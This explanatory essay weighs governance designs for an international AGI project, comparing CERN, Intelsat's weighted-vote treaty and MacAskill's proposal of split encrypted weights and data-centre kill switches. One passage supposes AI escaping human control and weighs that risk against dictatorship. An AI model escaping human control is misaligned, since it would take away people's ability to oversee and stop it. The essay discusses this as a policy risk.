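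Forethought asks of every safeguard what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it was strong enough. The most convincing answer is to limit from the start what the project can do. For instance, it might only train models and test their safety, while private companies adapted and sold them to the public. The project would then depend on outsiders for much of its influence, though it would still hold the original weights.

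Even with several firms, one could pull far ahead, so the danger would remain. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would conflict with tight security, because more companies would hold dangerous weights.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. It also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. Both judgements seem reasonable, but they depend partly on one's estimate of the risk that AI escapes human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from that cause below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for having a single organisation that could stop development.

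### A joint laboratory like CERN

Several countries could share a project so that no single government controlled it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model. Its 25 member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

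A CERN for AI would pool public money, chips and researchers in one laboratory. This would work well for safety research, because better ways to test models help more people as they spread. But it would be a poor way to develop the most powerful models, because publishing how to build one would help every state and criminal group with enough chips. The laboratory could keep its results secret, but it would then lose much of what attracts scientists to CERN.

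Equal voting is another obstacle. The United States would probably supply most of the chips and many of the researchers, and it is unlikely to accept the same vote as a country that supplied almost none of either. CERN also has no valuable product to divide among its members.

### A treaty company like Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, dealt with both problems. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other nations. Half of its shares were open to telecommunications carriers and half to the general public, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own the satellites jointly through Intelsat, with COMSAT as manager.

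Members put in capital, paid for the service they used, and received a return on their investment. COMSAT bought the technology from competing firms. Each country's firms got contracts in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their prices and quality were competitive. Every member had free access to the inventions and technical data.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5% as others joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the United States' share. For some of these, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%,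 so they could help the United States end a European veto, but it could not act alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The arrangement worked quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. To get this speed, the United States had to promise to renegotiate the arrangement. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, its votes could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT later lost its role as manager. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cables and other satellite systems had taken much of its business.

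The philosopher William MacAskill draws on this history to propose a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing developers to do the work.

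| | CERN | Intelsat, 1964 | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | One per country | Expected use | Share of ownership |
| American votes | None (not a member) | 60.1% at first | 52% |
| Important decisions | Usually a simple majority | United States plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who builds | The laboratory and visiting scientists | Competing contractors | One or more AI developers |
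| Access to the technology | Open publication | All members | Encrypted weights, split among the founders |

MacAskill's voting rule needs care because the United States could reach the two-thirds threshold alone. It would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15%, so all nine together would have 67%, just over two-thirds. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Companies could buy some of these shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23% and the treaty counted only shares with votes, the American portion would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The only real restraint on the United States would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

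Some of Intelsat's design would carry over well to an AI project. Weighted votes let the strongest country keep most of the control while giving its allies some, and a temporary agreement among a few countries is faster to reach than a global treaty. Allies would also have more to bargain with than they did over Intelsat. The United States needed little foreign technology to build satellites, but it depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

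The military value of AI makes sharing much harder. Armed forces kept their classified communications on separate satellites, but the same AI model might both run a company's accounts and plan a cyberattack. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multinational project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, which might be reason enough to reject such a project. MacAskill proposes splitting the encrypted weights so that unlocking them requires two-thirds of the founders. But the project has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computers at that point may be able to copy them.

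He would therefore also install kill switches in the data centres and give every founder's leaders access to them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so its allies would need to be sure that American officials could not secretly disable the switches.

The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part to copy. European governments accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. MacAskill's temporary treaty would last until five years after the project built AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might be so far ahead that it had no reason to give up votes.
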